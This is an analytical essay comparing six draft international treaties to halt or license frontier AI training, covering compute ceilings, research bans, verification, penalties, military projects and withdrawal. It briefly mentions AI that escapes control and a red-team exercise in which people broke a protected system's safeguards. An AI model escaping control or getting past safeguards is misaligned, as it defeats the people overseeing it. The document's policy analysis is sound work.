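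Under the draft, an attacking state needs credible evidence that the activity it targets is aimed at developing or deploying ASI. The draft presumes that aim only when somebody breaks the limits on training runs, so a laboratory that did banned research without an illegal run would have more protection than one that broke those limits. For example, a state that bombed a university over a new optimisation algorithm would have to show more than that the algorithm was on the prohibited list.

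The developer would still have few remedies. The Executive Council reviews an attack only after it has happened, and other parties promise not to retaliate against measured action. A company could not complain to the Council itself and would have to persuade its government to complain on its behalf. The draft names hardware and facilities as targets, not people, but its list is open-ended. The duty to minimise harm to civilians applies "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Negotiators should rule out attacks on researchers, which they could easily do.

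If the laboratory were in a state that had not joined, the agreement would not count as that state's consent to an attack on its territory. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers would dispute that training or designing an AI system is an armed attack.

### Freedom of research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as a practical necessity. Capabilities come from both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. This argument is sound if nobody should build ASI for decades, since the compute ceiling cannot keep falling for that long. It does not justify a research ban to anyone who wants a pause of only two or three years.

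Their second reply, that the restrictions can be narrow and do negligible damage outside AI, is much weaker. An algorithm that makes medical models cheaper to train may do the same for general ones. The ban on advances in chipmaking has even wider effects. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can easily tell AI chips from smartphone chips, but the same manufacturing processes can make both, so banning improvements to them would also hold back phones.

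The MIRI draft cites several precedents for restricting dangerous knowledge. American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies have placed secrecy orders on hundreds of patent applications related to cryptography. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA. These cases show that governments and scientists sometimes accept limits on research. They give less reason to expect that limits on AI research could be enforced, because companies and academics already know most of what a capable AI researcher needs, and the Asilomar limits were voluntary.

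The nuclear secrecy rule has also never been decisively tested in court. In 1979 the American government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines the legal challenges that an American scheme for classifying AI research might face, including those under the First Amendment and administrative law, and concludes that effective regulation is possible with careful implementation. A ban on teaching and publishing would be the hardest part to defend, since a treaty cannot override the US Constitution.

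### Surveillance of scientists

The research articles create a more personal risk of authoritarian abuse than the chip register does, because they give governments a reason to question scientists and track their jobs. Scher and colleagues reply, as they do for chips, that a company in control of an obedient ASI would threaten freedom far more. This may justify the agreement as a whole, but it does little to protect a dissident professor whose government uses the ban as a pretext for arrest. The safeguards they suggest, such as narrow legal powers and multilateral controls, would help if the text required them. Article VIII could at least require published reasons for each prohibition and an independent appeal for anyone accused.

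The MIRI draft also suggests a gentler measure, a programme that could support AI researchers whom the agreement put out of work. It would be similar to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Such a programme would probably win more cooperation than interviews, and it would not give an abusive government any new power to punish.

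### AI systems that do the research

Interviews, employment records and whistleblowers can reveal what people are doing, but they are much less useful if a company needs only a few engineers and assigns the rest of the work to AI. Article VIII would still apply, because the company would be responsible for research its systems carried out, but the CTB would struggle to find that research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether somebody is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing model is doing dangerous research.

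They answer that governments should act while models still fall short of that point, because delay could make verification impossible. The evidence since 2025, when they wrote, is mixed but suggests that this time is running out. In METR's preliminary tests in July 2026, AI agents made little headway on the NanoGPT problem after more than $10,000 of spending. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast gains by public models in the abilities that matter for AI research, and found these abilities harder to measure than before. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing, as early as 2027.

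The reply was reasonable in 2025, but it no longer meets the objection. An agreement signed now would leave the leading companies with models that already do a growing share of their research. Article XIII lets the CTB inspect training data to make sure that new models do not learn to automate AI research, but this would not affect existing models. To enforce Article VIII, inspectors would need to know what companies ask their models to do. Many AI companies already scan for users trying to make biological weapons, so a method exists, though Scher and colleagues doubt that it is comprehensive. Forbidden research would be harder to recognise, because a request to speed up training code can look much the same whether it comes from a hospital or a laboratory building a more powerful general model.

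## Where the drafts agree and differ on the three duties

All six main drafts cover training runs or the resulting models, so they can be compared directly. Only the MIRI draft also bans research itself. In the table, ControlAI's row is based on its licensing brief. TAISC's row is based on the review by Scholefield and colleagues, which does not cover the treaty's declarations or its procedure for changing limits.

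| Draft | Compute trigger | Permission | Declaration | Ban | Power to change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP | No named authority; developers "must show" safeguards | Large concentrations of chips, to "relevant international authorities" | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and ASI of any size | A future agency; a yearly conference reviews them |
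| TAISC | 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None available; above 10²³ only the joint laboratory may develop models | Not in the review | All development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not in the review |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, as an example | The regulator of a certified state | The state's rules and enforcement, to the IAIO; a chip register is optional | None required | The IAIO, with national regulators |
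| ControlAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | A national regulator | None to other states | Four capabilities, at any size | A national AI Safety Board |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Left to the AI safety institutes | None needed to start; public testers audit during training | Customers' use of compute, from cloud companies to "a designated authority" | Further work on a model with unacceptable risk | The institutes |
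| MIRI draft | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | An American and a Chinese inspector, both in writing | Training runs in advance and clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, to the CTB | Runs above the ceilings; prohibited research; ASI | The CTB, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

### Three training projects under six drafts

Three hypothetical projects illustrate the differences. A university trains a new model with 3 × 10²² FLOP, a company trains a new model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another company uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP to post-train a model whose weights are public. Each project takes place in a country that has joined the agreement in question. The chip counts use the earlier assumptions about an H100, and the results for Miotti and Wasil's treaty assume that negotiators add a conversion rule for 16-bit arithmetic.

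| Draft | University, 3 × 10²² FLOP | Company, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Post-training, 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Supervised | Banned | Banned |
| TAISC | Permitted | Banned | Undetermined |
| Trager and colleagues | Permitted | Supervised | Undetermined |
| ControlAI | Permitted | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
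| MIRI draft | Supervised | Banned | Banned |

The university's run needs about ten H100s for 90 days. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, the run falls in the regulated band, so the university would have to show that it follows national safeguards. The MIRI draft would require much heavier supervision. The university's government would report the run to the CTB with the code and data, and an American and a Chinese official would both have to visit the laboratory and sign.

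The run is below TAISC's lower threshold. It is a thirtieth of the size at which Trager and colleagues suggest a licence, and less than a three-hundredth of the size at which ControlAI would require one. ControlAI's four bans apply to models of any size, but only a very literal regulator would apply them to a model trained with a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let the safety institutes choose the threshold, so it is unclear whether it would cover the run. Of the thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, only the lowest would cover the university.

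The company training with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1,600 H100s for 90 days. Its run is five times the ceiling in both Miotti and Wasil's treaty and the MIRI draft, although the MIRI draft's CTB could exempt it if it served a purpose such as medical technology. TAISC would allow only the joint laboratory to do the work. Trager and colleagues would let the company go ahead with a licence for the project and another for the data centre, which needs one because it has more than 1,000 chips.

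ControlAI's brief would let the same run start without a training licence, because it is half the size that needs one. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, also co-wrote the treaty that bans the run. Under the brief, the data centre would need a compute licence, so its operator would have to check who the customer is, but nobody would examine the company's plans before the run started. The brief's capability bans might still apply, since they cover AI that improves or develops other AI, and a model of this size could probably help to write training code. A regulator could not tell whether the bans applied until the model existed.

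The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require an audit of the run if the institutes set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP or below, but not if they set it at 10²⁵. Whatever threshold they chose, it could not forbid the run in advance.

The post-training case also depends on how much compute went into the original model. Suppose it was 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and that the developer published the weights before any treaty existed. The company adds its 2 × 10²³ FLOP with 64 H100s over 90 days.

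The MIRI draft bans this post-training because it adds twice the compute the draft allows. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent major changes to them. The original model already exceeds the ceiling in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, so the state must prohibit the company from even possessing it.

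The two drafts reach different results if the numbers change. If the company added only 5 × 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft would allow the work with approval, while Miotti and Wasil's treaty would still ban it. If the original model were the size of GPT-3, Miotti and Wasil's treaty would put the larger post-training run under supervision, while the MIRI draft would still ban it.

The MIRI draft's post-training rule is also wider than its drafters intended. According to their commentary, the lower ceiling on post-training is meant for models that existed before the agreement, but the draft's definition of post-training also covers any training that follows a new model's pre-training. A company that used 2 × 10²³ FLOP to pre-train a new model and the same amount to post-train it would break the rule, yet it could ask for approval to use all 4 × 10²³ FLOP on pre-training. Negotiators could fix this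 by limiting the lower ceiling to older models.

The other four drafts do not clearly cover the post-training case. The review lists TAISC's thresholds but no rule on post-training. Trager and colleagues would license the development and deployment of models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but do not say whether modifying someone else's model counts as development. They expect regulators to prevent "impermissible forms of fine tuning" through security measures on deployed models, which can work only while someone still controls the weights.

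ControlAI's application licence doesn't apply, because it covers work on a licensed model and this one was too small to need a training licence. The company's 64 chips are also below the level that needs a compute licence. Only the capability bans could apply, and that again depends on what the finished model can do. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the institutes set the threshold and decide how to count compute, so they could include post-training or leave it out.

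### How much the drafts agree

All six drafts use training compute as their first trigger, although none treats it as a direct measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would limit models' capabilities directly if anyone could predict them. Article XI of Miotti and Wasil's treaty lets each state add rules based on benchmark scores, parameter counts or dangerous capabilities.

Only Miotti and Wasil's treaty, TAISC and the MIRI draft have both a lower threshold and a ceiling, and the band between them serves a different purpose in each. In Miotti and Wasil's treaty, developers working in the band must take precautions. In TAISC, work in the band is reserved for the joint laboratory. In the MIRI draft, the band also lets the CTB monitor medium-sized runs, which would show whether algorithms were improving despite the research ban. Trager and colleagues' design and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty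 each have one threshold for models, above which developers may continue under supervision.

Every draft except perhaps TAISC lets somebody revise the limits, because algorithms improve. The review does not describe TAISC's procedure. All the drafts also place duties on states, but most treaties do the same, so this similarity shows little about AI.

### Shared authors and borrowed ideas

The agreement among the six drafts is weaker evidence than it would be if six separate groups had written them, because Miotti or Tolga Bilge worked on three. Bilge proposed TAISC, and in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil name it, alongside the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, as a source of their treaty's principles. Bilge and Miotti later wrote *A Narrow Path* with Dave Kasten and James Newport.

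The Conditional AI Safety Treaty was based on a review of the earlier proposals, so its agreement with them is partly deliberate. Scholefield and colleagues, who proposed the treaty, thank Bilge for his insights and also thank José Jaime Villalobos, who co-wrote Trager and colleagues' paper.

The MIRI draft looks more independent. Its reference list includes the paper on MAGIC, which Miotti co-wrote, but not Miotti and Wasil's treaty. The draft still has close links to the certification proposal. Aaron Scher of MIRI worked on a 2025 report about verification with Robert Trager, Ben Harack and Anka Reuel, who had all worked on that proposal. Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the proposal, wrote or co-wrote seven of the works on MIRI's list.

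The drafts come from perhaps three partly separate groups, around Miotti, Trager and MIRI, who read one another's work and rely on much of the same research about computing. Laws that use compute thresholds add some outside support, since legislators in Brussels and California had to satisfy people with no interest in a treaty. There is some overlap here too, because Heim also co-wrote a 2025 paper on the European Union's threshold.

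Miotti and Wasil's treaty and the MIRI draft both set a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. One may have copied the other, or the match may be a coincidence. Scher and colleagues say they chose a level slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave room for better algorithms. Drafters also tend to choose powers of ten, and only 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ fall above GPT-3 but below the leading models of 2025, so a coincidence would not be surprising.

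The drafters' precedents match their designs quite well. Miotti and Wasil modelled their preamble on the NPT, as did the MIRI team, and both groups wrote prohibitions. Trager and colleagues looked to aviation, shipping and finance, where international bodies assess governments, and proposed certifying states. ControlAI drew on industrial safety and security boards and proposed licences. Scholefield and colleagues drew on the regulation of nuclear power stations, and their treaty includes audits, safety cases and checks on safety culture. The precedents may have shaped the designs, or the drafters may have chosen precedents that suited what they already wanted.

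Developers can calculate the size of a training run in advance, which is a good argument for basing controls on compute and a stronger one than the number of drafts that do so. No comparable argument supports a particular threshold, and the drafts' thresholds for controlling a training run range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

### A ceiling or permission under audit

Miotti and Wasil's treaty, TAISC and the MIRI draft would all set a ceiling that companies could not exceed, whatever tests of their models showed. Trager and colleagues and Scholefield and colleagues would let a company continue unless a regulator or tester found a reason to stop it. ControlAI's brief combines conditional licences with bans on capabilities. The drafters disagree mainly about whether officials can recognise a dangerous model in time.

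Scher and colleagues reject government licensing because "nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values, including regulators". They also want to stop development before a dangerous model exists, though they accept that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology.

How much an imperfect test matters depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose companies train 30 very large models a year, one in 20 is dangerous, and testers catch nine out of ten of those. The chance that a given run produces a dangerous model that passes is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one such model gets through in ten years is

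1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78 per cent.

If only one model in 10,000 is dangerous, the same testers would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of letting a dangerous one through in ten years. Tests that caught 99 dangerous models in 100 would cut the first figure to about 14 per cent, which is still far too high if the danger is human extinction. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who agree about the quality of today's tests can disagree about whether to rely on them.

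The proposals also focus on different harms. Trager and colleagues want a system that can address harms ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety, and a ceiling on new training does nothing about bias in a model already on sale. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce unemployment and misuse, but their main concern is an AI that nobody can control, where a single mistake might be enough to cause disaster.

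The MIRI team cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty is a good precedent for a numerical limit on an activity, but a weaker one for the stakes, because after an oversized nuclear test the other side could still protest or resume its own testing. The team fears that one illegal AI training run might leave nobody alive to respond.

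### Who checks the developer

The drafts by ControlAI and by Scholefield and colleagues rely mainly on national officials to oversee developers. Trager and colleagues would also have a national regulator oversee developers, but an international body would audit that regulator. Under the MIRI draft, foreign inspectors would inspect developers directly.

Trager and colleagues and the MIRI team both assume that great powers distrust each other. Trager and colleagues point out that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else, but have different interests in AI regulation. Some might use an international inspectorate to learn about a rival's leading companies, so they worry most about leaked methods. The MIRI team worries most about secret projects because it expects each superpower to suspect the other of hiding chips.

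Each approach to inspection suits the rest of its design. Trager and colleagues' system lets companies go on training larger models, so a rival who steals a better method can use it at once, and it makes sense to keep foreign inspectors away. Under MIRI's worldwide ceiling, the same rival could not lawfully use the method in a large run, so a leak would do less damage, while failing to find a secret laboratory could defeat the whole agreement. Swapping the two approaches would therefore be a mistake.

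The drafts also rely on different incentives. Trager and colleagues rely on trade. They suggest that a state should have to write the restrictions on trade with uncertified countries into its own law before it could be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic unless a government changed the law. They acknowledge that if one important market left, others could follow.

Scher and colleagues think trade would work too slowly. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else did. Scher argues that the treaty has to cover the whole world because superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere. This is why the MIRI draft includes sanctions and threats of force against outsiders. Scher's argument also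 makes Miotti and Wasil's rule that two ratifications are enough look weak, since they share much of the same fear.

National regulation without outside audits requires the most trust, because other governments have to believe that a country's officials will refuse permission to its most valuable company. The international inspections that Scholefield and colleagues suggest would help only partly, since the tests that decide whether to pause would probably remain under national control.

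### Declaring chips or training runs

Miotti and Wasil's treaty requires states to declare chips, and the MIRI draft requires them to declare both chips and training runs. A government that expects others to lie will want to know about chips, because its intelligence services can look for large data centres without anyone's permission, while one that expects honest reports but worries about what companies are doing will want to know about training runs. Arms control has mostly dealt with physical objects. Under START I in 1991, for example, the Americans and Soviets exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons, but a training run leaves nothing comparable to photograph.

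The three cases show how much depends on where drafters set the hardware cut-off. The company with 1,600 H100s exceeds all three cut-offs, which are 16 H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft, about 100 H100s in ControlAI's brief and 1,000 chips in Trager and colleagues' example. The company post-training an open model with 64 H100s would appear only on MIRI's register. The university's ten chips fall below all three, so even under the MIRI draft the CTB would probably learn of the run only if the university disclosed it.

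MIRI's is the only one of these thresholds that triggers a declaration to an international body. The other two determine which data centres need a national licence. Trager and colleagues' version of that licence would require the operator to report customers who train frontier models, which would help a regulator notice a company splitting a training run between several providers. Other governments would not receive those reports.

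Scholefield and colleagues rely instead on reports from cloud companies, which work for developers that rent their chips. The provision doesn't clearly cover a company that trains in its own data centre, because no cloud provider would be there to report it. Inspections and records of chip sales, which the treaty also provides for, would have to fill that gap.

### Banning systems or banning research

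The choice between banning systems and banning research depends largely on how long people expect a ban to last. Miotti and Wasil's treaty prohibits systems and relies on officials to lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. Article I defines "algorithmic improvement", but no later article uses the term. The MIRI team thinks a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so it drafted an agreement that could last for decades and also restricts research.

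The university's run shows what each choice costs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and officials lower a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP at the same rate, the ceiling reaches 3 × 10²² FLOP after

log(33) ÷ log(3) ≈ 3.2 years.

From then on, the university could not train its model at all. The MIRI draft's research ban is meant to slow the ceiling's fall, so under that draft the university could still apply for approval. But its computer scientists could not work on a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models. Using a research ban instead of a falling ceiling shifts the burden from people who train models to people who study how to train them.

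ControlAI's brief takes a middle position, banning AI that develops other AI without restricting human researchers. This makes sense if the main danger is that AI systems will improve one another too fast for people to follow.

Neither Trager and colleagues nor Scholefield and colleagues propose a research ban, because they are confident in testing. Under either proposal, a researcher who discovers a training method that needs less compute can publish it, and regulators can act once somebody uses it to train a model above the threshold. But if the method is efficient enough, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold, and nobody would be required to test it.

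## What the drafts leave unspecified

Officials turning any of these designs into national law would have to fill in many missing details. Some are technical and can wait, but others determine whether a regulator can refuse a company a license, who goes to prison, and whether a state may leave the treaty.

### What earns a licence

None of the drafts that would allow some large training runs has a complete test for deciding which ones. ControlAI's brief has the fullest list of what an applicant must submit. The MIRI draft has the only test an official could apply without much judgement, which is to compare the training code with a list of approved methods. Even if the code passes, either inspector may still refuse approval.

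Drafts that set a level of safety mostly do so with adjectives. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty refers to "unacceptable" risk. Scholefield and colleagues report that Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let only an international laboratory develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Two honest regulators could disagree about whether either word describes the risk of a given model.

The Montreal Protocol also leaves licensing criteria to governments, but it caps the total quantity of chemicals each country may use, which limits the damage a lax regulator can do. No AI draft caps a country's total training. If France required an outside audit and Canada accepted a signed statement from the company, both could claim to require "appropriate safeguards", and developers would have good reason to train in Canada.

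A workable clause would list the evidence an applicant must provide, such as an audit of security against theft, a shutdown procedure that has been tried, and the results of agreed tests on the company's previous model, since the new one does not exist yet. The clause would also have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be. One compromise between refusing all such applications and approving them all would be to approve only runs no larger than one the company has already completed without trouble.

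### Who decides, and how long they may take

*Taking control* leaves the band below Miotti and Wasil's ceiling to a "national or international regulator". The treaty therefore does not settle whether a government keeps control of its own companies. ControlAI describes a national regulator's powers in the most detail, but its brief sets no deadline for a decision. The September 2025 version of the MIRI draft included a deadline and an appeal, but the later version dropped both.

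An approval procedure without a deadline lets an official block a run without ever refusing it. It also favours the biggest developers, because delay is expensive. At the price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s, 10,000 of them cost more than $300 million. If they last four years, each month they stand idle wastes about $6.5 million. A large company can use its chips for something else while it waits, but a start-up that has rented them for a fixed period cannot.

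The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, deals better than the treaties with the period before a regulator exists. According to the summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency was running and had established rules and a review process. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Developers would therefore not need approval before an agency was able to grant it. But the summary sets no deadline for the agency to be ready, so a government could prolong the pause indefinitely by underfunding it.

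A treaty could have each state name one licensing authority and notify the other states. The authority would have a fixed period to decide, perhaps 60 days from a complete application, and would give written reasons for a refusal. If it missed the deadline, the safer rule would be that the company may not train but may appeal at once to a tribunal that can hear evidence about trade secrets in private.

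### Punishing an illegal training run

The MIRI draft goes further on penalties than the other treaty texts, but only for research. Article IX requires each state to punish people who conduct restricted research, but no article expressly requires a penalty for training a model above the ceiling. Under Article IV, a state that discovers such a training run must report and halt it, but could then leave everyone involved unpunished. A mathematician could therefore face a heavy fine for developing a better training algorithm while a company that exceeded the ceiling a hundredfold paid no fine. This is probably an oversight, which negotiators could correct by extending Article IX to illegal training.

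The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act specifies its penalties. Anyone who violated or tried to circumvent its pauses and prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as having to dissolve, lose their charter and permanently stop doing business. The Act is a bill, not a treaty, so it would bind nobody outside American jurisdiction even if it passed, and Cappelletti reported in September 2026 that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Treaty negotiators could still copy its separate penalties for people and companies and its coverage of attempts.

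The drafts should be more careful about using dissolution as a penalty. It is a plausible threat against a company that does little except train models. But dissolving Google would also close a search engine, an email service and a large cloud business, so its managers might reasonably doubt that a court would do it. The penalties in ControlAI's British bill, which are fines tied to worldwide turnover and forfeiture of the models, are less severe but more credible.

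The summary of the American bill does not specify what state of mind the offence requires, although in many legal systems a person is guilty of an attempt only if they meant to commit the crime. It is hard to prove that a developer meant to create a superintelligence, but easier to prove that it meant to exceed a compute ceiling, because it knows the planned size of the training run. A treaty could therefore require fines for careless breaches and prison for knowing or reckless ones, with no penalty for employees who promptly report a mistake.

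A treaty should also set a minimum penalty for the most serious offence. Extradition agreements usually cover only conduct punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. If one party treated illegal training as an administrative matter, a suspect who moved there probably could not be extradited.

### Developers and chips in different countries

Neither Miotti and Wasil's treaty nor the MIRI draft clearly requires states to apply their bans to their own nationals abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The MIRI draft comes closer, because it requires each state to prevent forbidden work within its "borders and jurisdictions", and a state's jurisdiction can include its citizens overseas. But states differ in how far they apply their laws to citizens abroad. A British engineer who joined a laboratory in a country outside the agreement might break no British law, and sanctions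 against the laboratory would not necessarily apply to the engineer.

Negotiators would have to settle whether customers from countries outside the MIRI agreement may rent chips in member countries. Suppose a company from a non-member country rents 300 H100s in Norway, a member, for 90 days. It could perform about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is in the supervised band. Article I reserves internationally supervised activities for parties and adds that "Non-Parties are denied such access". But in their commentary on Article VI, Scher and colleagues assume that outsiders may rent monitored chips in member countries, and mention banning them from renting chips or using members' models online as a possible further step.

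If the company may rent the chips, somebody has to report the run. Article IV covers runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", but here the data centre is in Norway and the customer is abroad. The licensing designs of Trager and colleagues and of ControlAI handle this better because they put duties on the data centre's operator. A treaty could do the same and make the state hosting the chips responsible for reporting and stopping a run. The customer's home state would prosecute if it was a party. Without such a rule, each government could wait for the other to act.

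### Governments' own projects

Miotti and Wasil's treaty has the clearest principle on military development, since its ban applies to "civilian or military" work. Its reporting rules are weaker because Article VIII requires civilian developers, but not military ones, to share evidence of dangerous capabilities. Other countries would therefore learn of a defence laboratory's discoveries only if its government kept its own promise to report them.

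The MIRI draft goes furthest on inspection. Article IV does not exempt military training runs, and Scher and colleagues list classified data among the sensitive material that the coalition's staff might see, with safeguards against disclosure. The Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army seem very unlikely to agree to that. In their notes on Article VII, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, many of which have nothing to do with AI.

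Licensing is a weak check when the regulator and the applicant belong to the same government. Few civilian agencies could overrule a defence ministry, and prosecutors rarely charge ministers for official acts. Other states would therefore have to check compliance, and they would need a way to do so without reading secret files.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider slow links between groups of chips especially promising, and Article VII of the MIRI draft also allows them. Under the earlier assumptions, a group of 128 H100s would take more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the equipment, but not to see any code. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about identifying a chip's work from its power consumption alone, at least where a capable state is trying to disguise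 it.

A clause on military sites could require states to declare them and accept limits on these connections. In return, inspectors would not have access to the data. A government could still train small secret models, but that seems acceptable if the clause brings the site into the agreement at all.

### Adding up the compute

The MIRI draft has the most careful counting rules, but they apply to each training run, and it leaves open how to combine runs on related models. This can cause trouble for entirely honest developers. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and 30 customers each adapt a copy with a further 10²² FLOP. If the rule added together all training that began with the same model, the total would be

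8 × 10²³ + 30 × 10²² = 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The twenty-first customer would take the total over the ceiling and might commit an offence because of what the first twenty had done. If the rule instead counted, for each model, only the compute used to train that model and the models it was derived from, every copy would stand at 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP and be legal. The second rule is better because the danger comes from what one model can do.

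Each developer would then have to pass on a record of the compute used to train the model so far. Reliable records often don't exist for older models that anyone can download, so a fixed limit on new training, like the MIRI draft's 10²³ FLOP, is a sensible substitute.

A small model trained on text written by a larger one is a harder case. The MIRI draft counts only computation that changes a model's parameters, so a company could run an old model for months to produce training data without adding to the new model's total. The new model might inherit much of the old one's ability. Counting all the compute behind the old model would go too far, because a large share of the text on the internet now comes from AI. It would be reasonable to count the compute used to produce data specifically for the new model.

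Other states also need a way to check the totals. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre operator records what its chips did, lets others verify the records, and shows that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow an illegal run. A site with 1,000 H100s has 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours on the earlier assumptions. Inspectors would have to confirm how about 68 per cent of the site's chip-hours were used before they could rule out such a run. The accounting must cover all of a developer's sites, because developers may split work to stay under a threshold.

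### Leaving the treaty and ending the limits

A treaty of this kind needs rules for how one state can withdraw and for what all the parties do when they think the danger has passed. The drafts are more precise about withdrawal.

Under Article XIII of Miotti and Wasil's treaty, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain those events to the Secretary-General of the United Nations and can leave after six months. The wording comes from arms control, where each state judges for itself whether an event qualifies. A government could cite a rival's sudden advance in algorithms, when the other parties would most want it to stay. It would also keep all its chips, so it could exceed the ceiling as quickly as a state that expelled its inspectors.

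The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which Article XV obliges the departing state to remove its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other states may still use force against it if they find credible evidence that it is pursuing ASI. These terms would probably deter a small country, but a superpower that had decided to race would be very unlikely to give up its data centres first. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT.

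They suggest stronger measures that they left out of the text. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular renewal by several governments, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. These measures would be better than any notice period because they would work without the departing state's cooperation. But they would be very hard to agree on because they would let a foreign government turn off services that hospitals and banks might depend on.

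Ending the limits for everyone has received much less thought. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these treaties sets out criteria for ending it entirely, and their exit terms mostly regulate how a state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke therefore distinguishes conditions for ending an agreement from conditions for relaxing it, for example by raising the compute ceiling in steps, and proposes a way for governments to arrive at conditions for relaxing it.

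| | Miotti and Wasil | MIRI draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No fixed term | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice before one state leaves | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Its chips | It keeps them | It gives up or disables its larger clusters | No requirement |
| Relaxing the limits for everyone | A future agency, on "compelling evidence" of safety | The United States and China, if both agree | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |

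Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on an estimate of how quickly an outsider could catch up. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a training run at the ceiling, it would still have to build a data centre, and the fastest such project so far took about four months. A party that gave notice when construction began could therefore leave the agreement by the time it finished. The MIRI draft's longer period guards against danger from the withdrawing state itself. Finke assumes an agreement among China and the NATO countries, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. That seems right, because a short notice period helps the parties respond to outsiders but leaves them little time to respond to one another.

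Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that might justify lifting their halt, but they list them in the main paper and not in the draft articles. Researchers might need to have solved alignment problems successfully for years and to agree that their methods work on ASI. Lifting the halt might also require strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft's research ban could prohibit some of the research needed to meet the first condition.

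A treaty could set more measurable conditions for relaxing its limits, but these can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon. Counting real accidents is no better, because a good record for small models is weak evidence that larger ones are safe.

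Nobody can write good conditions for relaxing the restrictions yet, so Finke would leave the job to an organisation set up during the agreement's first five years. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke takes the ozone regime as a model, except that the restrictions would apply from the start and only the terms for relaxing them would come later. This division of work is sensible, and the organisation could learn from how research fared under the limits.

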